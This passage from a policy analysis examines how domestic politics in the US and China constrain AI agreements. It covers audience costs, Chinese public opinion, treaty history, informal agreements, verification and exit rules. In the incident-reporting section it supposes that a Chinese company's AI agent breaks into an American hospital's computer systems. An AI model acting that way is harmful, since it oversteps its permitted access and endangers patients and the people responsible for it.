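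Hamaguchi's majority was enough to get the treaty ratified but not to protect it afterwards. The dispute over it was only one cause of its collapse, since the Depression and the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 also strengthened the nationalists. China today differs because the Communist Party controls the armed forces much more tightly than Japan's cabinet did, and no opposition party can take up an admiral's complaint in public.

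### Insiders who can remove a leader

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many authoritarian leaders also face audience costs, because members of the ruling group can punish them for backing down. For this to happen, those members must be able to organise against the leader, they must disapprove of backing down, and foreign governments must be able to see that he is vulnerable.

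Insiders can most easily organise against a leader who does not personally control the secret police or decide who holds high office. In 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him only after the KGB, the Soviet security service, agreed to cooperate. Nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards. In a personalist regime, where one man controls the police and appointments, plotters risk arrest and may lose their jobs even if they succeed.

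Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If a government's threats are believable, the country it threatens should be less likely to respond with military action. After allowing for differences such as military power, she estimated that targets responded this way about 27 per cent of the time when a democracy or a single-party state made the threat, 37 per cent when a military regime did, and 48 per cent when a personalist ruler did. This evidence is indirect, because a target may give way for reasons unrelated to the other leader's position at home.

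China after Mao Zedong was a fairly typical single-party state. Xi has since removed the presidential term limit and purged many senior generals, which makes him look more like a personalist ruler. If so, his colleagues can do less to stop him from making a concession on AI, and American negotiators therefore have less reason to believe a Chinese official who says the party would never accept one.

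### Protests that Beijing allows or stops

*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that protests against foreign countries give Beijing a way to signal resolve. Once protests are under way, they are politically damaging to stop and may turn against the government. Allowing them is therefore a real risk, and foreign governments can see that conceding would increase it. If Beijing stops the protests early, it keeps its freedom to compromise.

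She compares two crises with the United States. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Beijing let thousands of students march on the American embassy and throw stones at it. In April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died. This time the authorities prevented demonstrations and released the American crew after 11 days.

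China does not always compromise when it suppresses street protest, however. In 2012 China and the Philippines confronted each other over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. Chinese police stopped people who tried to demonstrate, yet China took control of the reef. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that a wave of online anger helped deter the Philippines from resisting. In his account, the anger draws foreigners' attention to a threat, and the government's visible control of that anger reassures them that China will not carry out the threat if they comply.

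Both theories work best for disputes that make people angry. A collision or a contested reef gives people something concrete to react to, whereas a cap on compute is abstract. Beijing could perhaps stir up anger over American chip controls, but it would find it harder to persuade Washington that a model-testing agreement would set off protests.

### What Chinese citizens disapprove of

Experiments suggest that Chinese citizens judge their government's foreign policy. In a 2019 article, *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Allan Dafoe asked people how well the government was handling its territorial and maritime disputes. One experiment used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded only some participants of recent events. Participants disapproved more of inaction if the government had first made an explicit threat to use force, but they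 approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed.

The two surveys described in *Here’s what China’s people really think about the South China Sea* (Weiss, 2016) ran between October 2015 and March 2016. During that time, American warships sailed near Chinese-claimed islands on 27 October and 30 January, and approval of the Chinese government dipped after each patrol. Approval also fell when the researchers reminded people that American bombers had flown through a zone where China demanded notice of flights. So the public noticed when foreigners defied China, even though the patrols, which Washington considered routine, did China no material harm.

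Li and Chen (2018) similarly found that Chinese adults, in a sample of 5,375, disapproved of empty threats and broken commitments because they worried about China's international reputation. This could make a promise on AI slightly more believable, since the leadership would lose some support by breaking it. But people can object only if they learn of the breach, and the government largely controls whether they do.

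Chinese citizens also weigh the economic cost of standing firm. In August 2018 and January 2019, Yue (2021, *Harnessing the Masses*) showed more than 3,000 of them different hypothetical outcomes of the trade war with the United States. Standing firm raised approval because people cared about China's reputation for resolve, but lowered it because they feared economic losses. The economic effect was less than a fifth as large as the reputational one in August, and about half as large by January, after the tariffs had escalated. Among people who viewed the United States more favourably, the two effects were almost equal.

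The change over five months suggests that pressure on Beijing to stand firm can weaken as people start to feel the consequences. That may not help an AI agreement much, because refusing a cap on compute would do ordinary Chinese people no immediate harm, while accepting one might.

### Can the leadership sell any deal?

Censorship and state media give the Chinese government a way to avoid these pressures. It can keep a concession out of the news, delete complaints and have state media describe the result as a victory. In one experiment in China, government-controlled media moved viewers towards the government's position by changing how they described an issue. The effect held for both foreign and domestic policy, whatever viewers had believed before, and lasted up to 48 hours.

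The government can also give people reasons to accept restraint. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) used a 2015 experiment about a conflict with Japan to test several ways for leaders to reduce public anger: threatening economic sanctions instead of force, saying that China was a peaceful nation, accepting United Nations mediation, or pointing to the harm war would do to China's development. Weiss and Dafoe likewise found that people approved more of restraint when the government promised it would lead to future success.

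China's record on its borders supports the same conclusion. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and found that Beijing had offered concessions in 17 of them. Most were over remote land frontiers that few Chinese people thought about, so they resemble the arms treaties that American voters hardly noticed.

A gas agreement with Japan is a better test because many Chinese people resent Japan. In June 2008, the two governments agreed in principle to develop gas fields together in the East China Sea. Chinese nationalists online accused their government of selling out, and officials had to insist that China had given up no rights. The governments did not begin negotiating the treaty needed to carry out the deal until 2010, and China suspended the talks that September after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain. Public anger probably contributed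 to the delay, but Chinese oil interests and the navy also had reasons to dislike the deal.

Censorship gives the leadership a lot of room to negotiate, but not unlimited room. Yue compared official messages with posts on Weibo, a social media site, and found that they differed considerably even during the trade war. Weiss points out that a hawkish public can also make Beijing more careful, because the government does not want to create expectations it cannot meet.

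Foreign pressure can reduce Beijing's room to compromise. Quek and Johnston found that American military threats might make the Chinese public more hostile and prevent leaders from backing down. A demand about AI is milder than a military threat, but an American official who boasts of having forced China to accept inspectors would make the agreement harder to defend in Beijing.

### The ministries and the armed forces

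Officials are probably a bigger obstacle to AI talks than the public is. According to Asia Society, no single Chinese body has both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The foreign ministry can negotiate, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that would have to keep its promises. Xi has also divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders, so none of them controls the whole subject.

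| Promise to Washington | Who in China would probably have to act |
|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | The internet regulator, the police and state-security ministries, and the company concerned |
| Exchange testing methods | The internet regulator, standards bodies and research laboratories |
| Cap computing power | The state planning commission and the industry ministry |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | The armed forces, under the Central Military Commission |

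At the Geneva talks in 2024, the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the internet regulator supported the foreign ministry, according to Geopolitechs. Those agencies could discuss civilian AI, but a promise about weapons would also have to involve the armed forces, which follow commercial AI through their own organisation.

China could sincerely promise to report AI incidents through a channel with the United States and still fail to do so, which would be involuntary defection. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into an American hospital's computer systems. The company might tell the police, and the police might treat the matter as a state secret. The foreign ministry would then have nothing to report when Washington called.

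Xi could overcome much of this by taking a personal interest, so the officials who shape his view of AI matter a great deal. They include Cai Qi, his chief of staff, whose party posts give him influence over the internet regulator and the security services, and Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees science and technology policy. If Cai told Xi that a limit was safe, that might help an agreement in Beijing as much as an expert senator's endorsement does in Washington. If Ding warned that the limit would slow Chinese industry, Xi might refuse to sign the agreement, whatever the foreign ministry had negotiated.

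Divided agencies are a problem for Washington too, but American officials often argue in the press, as Bessent and Lutnick did over chip exports, so Beijing can learn who opposes what. American negotiators know far less about disputes within the Chinese government.

### The unequal treaties and suspicion of safety talk

Chinese schools and state media teach that foreign powers humiliated China in the century after the First Opium War. The "unequal treaties" that began with the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842 forced China to give up Hong Kong, open its ports and accept limits on the import duties it could charge. Later treaties exempted many foreigners in China from the jurisdiction of Chinese courts.

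This history can both help and endanger the government. Weiss reports that people approved more of China's current foreign policy after a reminder of "national humiliation". But an agreement that looked like another unequal treaty would give critics powerful language to use against the government. A compute cap might look like such a treaty if it fixed China's share below America's, or if foreign inspectors entered Chinese data centres while Washington kept its controls on chips.

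China has rejected arms control for a related reason before. In 1963, Beijing denounced the partial test-ban treaty as a fraud intended to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. It tested its own bomb the following year. Many Chinese officials may see a limit on AI the same way, because it would require a country that is behind to stop catching up.

A Chinese reader could easily conclude that, for the United States, AI safety and containment are the same policy. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the conditions Washington set in January for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Part of the revenue would go to the American government, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. The paper says this raised fears of tampering and hidden access, and that accepting the terms could amount to recognising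 Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. It adds that Anthropic published its case for tighter chip controls, which rests partly on safety, during the May summit.

Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan, stated the objection most directly that month. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments and compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. She still supported sharing incident reports and testing methods if both sides did so.

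*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that other Chinese experts were also willing to talk. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow exchanges on testing and incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the Lima understanding by agreeing more detailed limits on AI in nuclear command and bringing in Britain, France and Russia. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead other countries towards effective rules.

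These views are evidence of what officials may discuss, but not of how much opposition exists, because someone in the security services who thought the talks were a mistake would be unlikely to publish that opinion. The experts also disagree about who should take part. Cai insisted that a few technological powers must not form a closed club, which fits Beijing's preference for the United Nations but could slow a bilateral deal.

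### What Beijing told its own public

Official statements in 2026 presented the talks as cooperation between equals. Just before the May summit, the party newspaper *People's Daily* described AI safety, like climate change, as a challenge China and the United States shared. On 19 May, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries, as "major AI powers", should work together to promote AI development and governance. Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first left Trump and Bessent to mention it in interviews.

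Those interviews could have embarrassed Beijing, because both men said that China was well behind. The Fudan researchers reported Bessent's remark but concluded that the United States had publicly acknowledged China for the first time as a competitor "on equal footing". They added that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a widely used ranking. Chinese readers could therefore see the talks as a sign of China's strength.

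China's later accounts, of the September and Shenzhen summits, took the same approach. They left out Trump's name for AI and Bessent's military promise, and gave the public no concession to object to. They also committed the government to very little, so it could later drop the talks without appearing to break its word. The simplest explanation for the lack of concessions in these accounts may be that China had not made any.

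For months before an international tribunal ruled against China on the South China Sea in July 2016, state media publicly rejected the tribunal's authority. Chubb (2023), in *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs*, asks whether governments publicise such setbacks to mobilise people, threaten foreigners, divert attention or calm the public. Weiss suggests that the campaign may have made the defeat easier for the public to accept, because about 60 per cent of the people she and Dafoe surveyed had expected arbitration of China's disputes to bring at least a partial victory. Beijing has given the AI talks much less publicity, which is consistent with a government that wants to keep its options open.

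China responded to the American chip rule in November by threatening countermeasures, but the Shenzhen summit went ahead as planned. This fits the finding that tough talk can satisfy people by itself.

### Who gains from the uneven constraint?

Trump's domestic constraints are easier for the other side to see than Xi's. Chinese officials can read a US law that bans chip sales, but Xi has nothing comparable to show the Americans, who know that his government controls most of what the Chinese public hears.

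Foreigners give some weight to Chinese public opinion. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* asked experts in the Indo-Pacific about hypothetical crises, before and after the Beijing of the scenarios issued a public threat, encouraged anger online and allowed demonstrations. Afterwards the experts thought China more likely to use force and less likely to back down, but the policies they favoured generally shifted against China's interests. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* made a similar comparison among citizens of 11 countries. If Americans reacted like the experts, a display of Chinese anger over AI would convince them that Xi could not compromise and lead them to prepare for a longer race.

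Xi should have the advantage when it comes to carrying out a promise, since no Senate can reject it and no election will replace him with an opponent. But Washington also has to ask whether he would choose to keep it. Suppose that each government makes a promise on compute, with these chances:

| | Able to carry it out | Willing, if able | Promise kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 90% | 54% |
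| China | 95% | 50% | About 48% |

In this example, China is much better able than the United States to deliver what it promises, but its promise is slightly less reliable. Inspectors could make the Chinese government more willing to comply, but the American president would still have to win the necessary votes.

The trade agreement that the Trump administration and China signed in January 2020 suggests that Beijing's ability to deliver also has limits. China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, on top of 2017 levels. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the extra. The pandemic disrupted trade, and the targets were unrealistic from the start, so this does not prove that Beijing intended to cheat. But the leadership's signature was not enough to make Chinese state companies and ministries deliver the purchases. Under a compute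 cap, they would have to limit for years the computing capacity that the same leadership had urged them to build.

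## Can informal agreements escape the constraint, and at what cost?

The trade agreement that the United States and China signed in January 2020 never went to Congress for approval. Trump concluded it as an executive agreement, which binds the country without the Senate's two-thirds vote. A president can also make a non-binding agreement on almost any subject. Either way he avoids the formal vote, but his successor may abandon the agreement, courts may suspend the regulations that carry it out, and Congress may refuse to pay for it.

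### The decline of the treaty

In 2015 the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty. Kerry, who had spent 28 years in the Senate, said it had "become physically impossible" to get treaties through it. He was exaggerating, since he had helped to win the vote on New START five years earlier, but presidents had been submitting fewer treaties for decades. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, give these averages:

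| President | Treaties sent to the Senate each year | Executive agreements each year |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | About 23 | 257 |
| George W. Bush | About 12 | 230 |
| Barack Obama | About 5 | 148 |

Trump submitted five treaties to the Senate in his first three and a half years in office. By 2018, about 94 per cent of US international agreements were executive agreements, according to research cited in a court case on law.co. But executive agreements were also becoming rarer, so they had not simply replaced treaties.

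Non-binding agreements had become more common by 2016. Bradley and colleagues collected more than 800 joint statements and more than 2,400 longer documents from 34 agencies, and they had to sue to get some of them. Their collection is incomplete, but by then the number of new non-binding agreements it contained each year was close to or above the number of new binding ones on the government's full list.

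Most of these documents have little to do with avoiding the Senate. Among the longer ones, 57 per cent provide for regulators to cooperate and 53 per cent for exchanging information. Officials like them because they are quick to make. One at the Federal Trade Commission described getting the State Department's approval as a short exchange of emails. Other countries are also making more of them, including countries with no equivalent of the two-thirds rule. Avoiding the Senate mattered much more for the largest agreements. Bradley and colleagues conclude that the Obama administration made the Iran deal and its Paris climate pledge non-binding mainly because it could not get consent from Congress.

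The main drawback of informal agreements is that they are less credible. A government that wins an open vote shows its partners how much support an agreement has at home, which a president's word alone cannot do. In the talks that led to SORT, the treaty on nuclear warheads, Bush first proposed a non-binding agreement, but President Vladimir Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure the United States was firmly committed.

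### What presidents must now disclose

For a long time, presidents had no general duty to tell Congress about non-binding agreements. A December 2022 law requires the State Department to report the important ones to Congress and publish them. It took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The department must also describe in detail the legal authority for each agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*.

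The law covers a non-binding agreement if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy. It also covers any agreement that the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests in writing, so the minority party can force disclosure. But it exempts agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The law would probably cover the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi established in September 2026. It might not cover an understanding on military AI if the Pentagon concluded it. American officials reported such an understanding from Shenzhen, but it has no published text.

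The duty to publish agreements is effective only as far as it is enforced. In March 2026 the Lawfare Institute, a non-profit organisation, sued the State Department, alleging that the department had published no agreements since staff cuts in July 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected in July that transparency is different from consent, since even full disclosure would not give Congress a vote. Disclosure does give opponents a text to criticise, and the press a chance to report on an agreement before the president has carried it out.

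### One word in Paris

The Senate's 95–0 resolution before Kyoto still affected climate talks 18 years later. American negotiators arrived in Paris in December 2015 wanting an agreement that Obama could join without the Senate's approval. So the agreement let each government set its own target for cutting emissions. It legally required governments to submit targets and report on them, but not to meet them. Obama's lawyers could then argue that the binding parts rested on existing law and on a 1992 climate convention that the Senate had approved.

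On 12 December, the last day, the French hosts circulated the final text. Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide targets, where earlier drafts had said "should". American lawyers noticed the change, and Kerry told the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, that the United States could not support the agreement with that word in it. The closing session was delayed while diplomats made sure that other governments would accept a correction. An official then read out the correction along with several minor ones, and Fabius declared the agreement adopted.

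"Shall" would have created a new legal obligation to undertake such targets and made the case for bypassing the Senate much weaker. The change removed a duty from rich countries alone, so developing countries had an obvious reason to object. They allowed it, probably because most preferred a weaker text to an agreement without the United States. The Senate thus influenced the legal form of the whole agreement without holding a vote.

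Obama still needed domestic law to meet the American pledge to cut emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. He relied on regulations made under older statutes, above all a plan to limit emissions from power stations. The House and Senate both voted to block the rules, and Obama vetoed the resolutions. In February 2016, before the United States had joined the agreement, the Supreme Court suspended the power-station plan, which never took effect. Obama also promised $3 billion to a climate fund for poorer countries and had paid $1 billion of it when he left office.

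Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement. Article 28 allows a country to give notice only after three years of membership, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The first American withdrawal therefore took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined the following February. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and because the three-year wait was over, the United States was out a year later. *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law* (Cogan, 2025) lists several other agreements and institutions that Trump left at the start of his second term.

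The Paris Agreement's exit clause made withdrawal take almost as long as a presidential term, so American voters could choose a new president before the first US departure had lasted three months. The clause protected membership better than compliance, however, because Trump's administration had been dismantling climate regulations since 2017. Countries also do not always meet their legal duty to report. New targets were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by that September, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

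### The Iran deal and its opponents

The July 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was a political commitment that nobody signed. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections of its sites. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted sanctions. President Obama could carry out the American part alone because Congress had given presidents the power to waive most of the sanctions it had imposed.

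Republicans attacked the form of the Iran nuclear deal before it was concluded. On 9 March 2015, 47 senators led by Tom Cotton told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an agreement Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen". They were trying to influence the other side of the negotiation directly, by telling Iran that Obama might be unable to deliver. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that a new government could not simply cancel its predecessor's promises, and insisted that the deal would be binding even though the Obama administration said it would not be.

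The letter did not stop the talks, but members of both parties wanted a say in the deal. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act passed the Senate by 98 to 1 and the House by 400 to 25 that May. Obama had threatened to veto an earlier version but accepted this one. The act barred him from waiving sanctions while Congress examined the deal and let Congress pass a resolution to block the waivers.

Obama could veto such a resolution, and opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Under the review law he therefore needed only 34 senators to uphold his veto, whereas a treaty would have required 67 to approve it. He still had to seek votes in Congress, and in August he wrote to Representative Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat, promising continued pressure on Iran and more help for Israel. Presidents offer similar concessions to win support for treaties.

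By early September, Obama had the support of more than 34 senators. On 10 September, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution and proceed to a final vote, but the motion needed 60 votes, so the resolution never reached Obama. The next day, the House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal, but that vote had no legal force. Bradley and colleagues note that majorities in both houses opposed an agreement that then took effect.

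Most Americans with an opinion opposed the Iran deal. In a Pew survey in September 2015, 21 per cent approved and 49 per cent disapproved. The answers depended on the question, since a majority had supported the deal in a July poll that described its terms. The deal survived this opposition, whereas the test-ban treaty had failed in 1999 despite majority public support, partly because the voting rules were different. Clinton had needed 67 senators to approve the treaty and got 48, while Obama needed only 41 to prevent a final vote on the deal and had 42.

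The letter's prediction came true. The review law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. Trump stopped certifying in October 2017, which gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions by a fast procedure, but the Republican Congress did not use it. Trump left the deal himself on 8 May 2018 and reimposed the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. When Biden tried to revive the deal, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave, and he could not give one.

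Trump's own memorandum of understanding with Iran in 2026 has raised the same question about the role of Congress. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that the State Department must now report such documents, which it did not have to do in 2015.

### Would a treaty have lasted longer?

Presidents also leave treaties. The Constitution does not say how the United States withdraws from one, and George W. Bush and Trump withdrew from the two treaties below without asking the Senate.

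| Agreement | How Congress dealt with it | Took effect | First US exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on missile defences | Senate approved, 88–2 | 1972 | 2002 |
| INF treaty | Senate approved, 93–5 | 1988 | 2019 |
| Paris Agreement | No vote to approve it | 2016 | 2020 |
| Iran deal | Failed to block it | 2016 | 2018 |

The treaties lasted about 30 years and the informal agreements no more than four, but the legal form may explain little of the difference. A treaty that wins 88 or 93 Senate votes has support in both parties, so a new president has less to gain by leaving it. Even if Obama had somehow made the Iran deal a treaty despite the same opposition, Trump could still have left it. The parties were also further apart in 2016 than in 1972 or 1988. Informal agreements can last when both sides continue to benefit. The non-binding Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States and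 China set out principles for their relations, still matters.

Avoiding the two-thirds vote therefore lets a president make an agreement that his opponents dislike, but their dislike makes it fragile. In the earlier example, where each extra percentage point of a cut in compute loses one senator's vote, a treaty could contain a cut of at most 34 per cent and an ordinary law one of at most 50 per cent. Under a review law like the one for Iran, the president could promise a cut of up to 67 per cent, because 34 supporters could uphold his veto.

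Suppose the president promises 50 per cent informally and a new president takes office after four years. Over eight years, a 34 per cent treaty that is certain to survive is worth 8 × 34 = 272 points. The informal deal is worth 4 × 50 = 200 points in the first four years, and another 200 if the successor keeps it. The informal deal therefore produces more restraint on average if the chance that the successor keeps it is above 36 per cent. But the other country risks giving up its own computing power for four years in return for a promise that then lapses, so it will ask for more at the start or offer less.

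The calculation also assumes that the president can impose the cut without a new law, as Obama could when waiving sanctions. But a president probably could not cap private companies' computing power without one.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One AI agreement is a formal treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. It requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government that signs must also ratify the convention before these duties bind it.

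By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States had signed without ratifying. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

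The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. At least four more ratifications are needed after the European Union's, and three must come from member states because the Union is not one. If all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

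The negotiators weakened the convention to attract signatures. The hardest question was whether it should cover private companies, which build most advanced AI. The United States and some other governments wanted to limit the obligations to public authorities, while the European Commission wanted companies included. Under the compromise, each government must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act. The convention also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt national security activities. It bans no use of AI, and each government need only assess whether bans are necessary.

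These concessions helped to secure Biden's signature, but Trump has not acted on it, and he opposes international regulation of AI. Negotiators at Kyoto also weakened the terms for an American administration that could not ratify. Other governments may have wanted the same exceptions for themselves, so the concessions were not necessarily wasted. Still, two years after the convention opened, the EU was the only signatory to have ratified it. The EU already had a law to carry out the convention, so it could join without changing what its companies had to do.

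### Which AI promises need a law

A government can open an AI incident channel with the officials and money it already has. Kennedy's administration set up the first direct line to Moscow in 1963 through a memorandum that never went to the Senate. Exchanges of testing methods resemble the hundreds of informal arrangements that American regulators already have with their foreign counterparts.

| Promise | What a US president could do alone | What would probably need Congress |
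|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Open the line and staff it | A national duty on companies to report incidents |
| Exchange of testing methods | Share the government's own work and that of willing companies | Power to compel tests |
| Human control of military AI | Give orders to the armed forces | Nothing, unless Congress wants the rule to outlast him |
| Inspection of data centres | Admit inspectors to government sites | Entry to private sites, protection of trade secrets, and money |
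| Compute cap | Limit government projects | Power to limit private companies |

Informal promises suit the first three rows because each side can stop cooperating if the other does, and neither loses much. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. They announced this in separate statements, as the two governments did with the AI dialogue in 2026. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The deal may have reduced hacking while it lasted, and the United States lost little by making it.

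Even inspections can sometimes be arranged through informal agreements. Bradley and colleagues found terms on inspections in 20 per cent of the longer non-binding agreements in their collection. A drug company will often admit a foreign regulator because it wants to sell in that regulator's country. An American AI company would have no such reason to admit Chinese inspectors, so the US government would need the power to compel it.

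*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could locate chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras to check that none are removed. To detect secret training of large models, inspectors could require each centre to keep a register of its work, then rerun some of that work in a facility both governments trust. Since developers can spread training across many sites, centres with only about 5,000 chips might need monitoring too.

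Most of the technology that would make verification less intrusive is years from being ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace it, so an early agreement would need wide powers of entry. A later one might rely on chips that report their own location, which a legislature might find easier to accept.

The treaty banning chemical weapons shows how long such laws can take. The Senate approved it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law allowing inspections of private companies until October 1998, and inspectors did not begin visiting American chemical companies until 2000. The need for this law also gave Congress a second opportunity, after ratification, to weaken what the negotiators had agreed. The law let the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

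A president might try to impose a compute cap by regulation, as Obama tried to do with power-station emissions. In 2023 Biden issued an order that used a law on industrial production to make companies report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A cap would also have to survive the courts. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against the approach behind Obama's plan and said that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, which would very likely include limiting the growth of the AI industry.

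### Duration and exit

A cap on compute would probably have to last longer than one presidency. In Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the research group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035, and restart it in 2040. American support for the agreement would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 and several congressional elections.

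Finke proposes a shorter first term of five years for a cap on the computing power used to train AI. During that time, a new international organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of an advanced data centre so far took about that long, and a country inside the agreement would need time to respond to a rival outside it.

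Congress would have reason to demand a say in each of these decisions, and whether it got one would depend partly on the wording of the original agreement. New START allowed one extension of up to five years, so Biden could extend the treaty in 2021 without returning to the Senate, although Russia's parliament did vote on the extension. If an AI agreement left the conditions for raising the cap to later negotiation, senators might refuse to approve rules they had not seen, or insist on voting again once they were negotiated.

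Delay could be more dangerous for an AI agreement than for most others. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would reach the frontier sooner and leave its rival less time to respond. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. Cooperation is worthwhile for both countries only while the time available to respond is at least 6.89 months, which in Gan's main example is true until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, cooperation is never worthwhile.

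The numbers depend on assumptions that Gan calls illustrative, and a full pause differs from Finke's cap, under which development continues. But the example suggests how domestic politics could undermine verification. The law on chemical inspections came 18 months after the Senate's vote, about as long as cooperation lasts in the example. Governments could pass the necessary laws before starting a pause, but the pause would then start later. Restrictions on what inspectors may see would also make it more expensive to monitor with the same degree of confidence.

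Exit rules present a similar difficulty. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The courts have not tested that law, but Congress could attach the same condition to an AI agreement, which would give China more reason to believe an American promise. The condition would also slow the American response if China cheated. Four months' notice would use up more than half of the 6.89 months in Gan's example, before any debate in Congress. International law lets a country suspend a treaty after the other side seriously breaches it, so negotiators could require a vote for ordinary withdrawal and let the president act alone when inspectors had found a violation.
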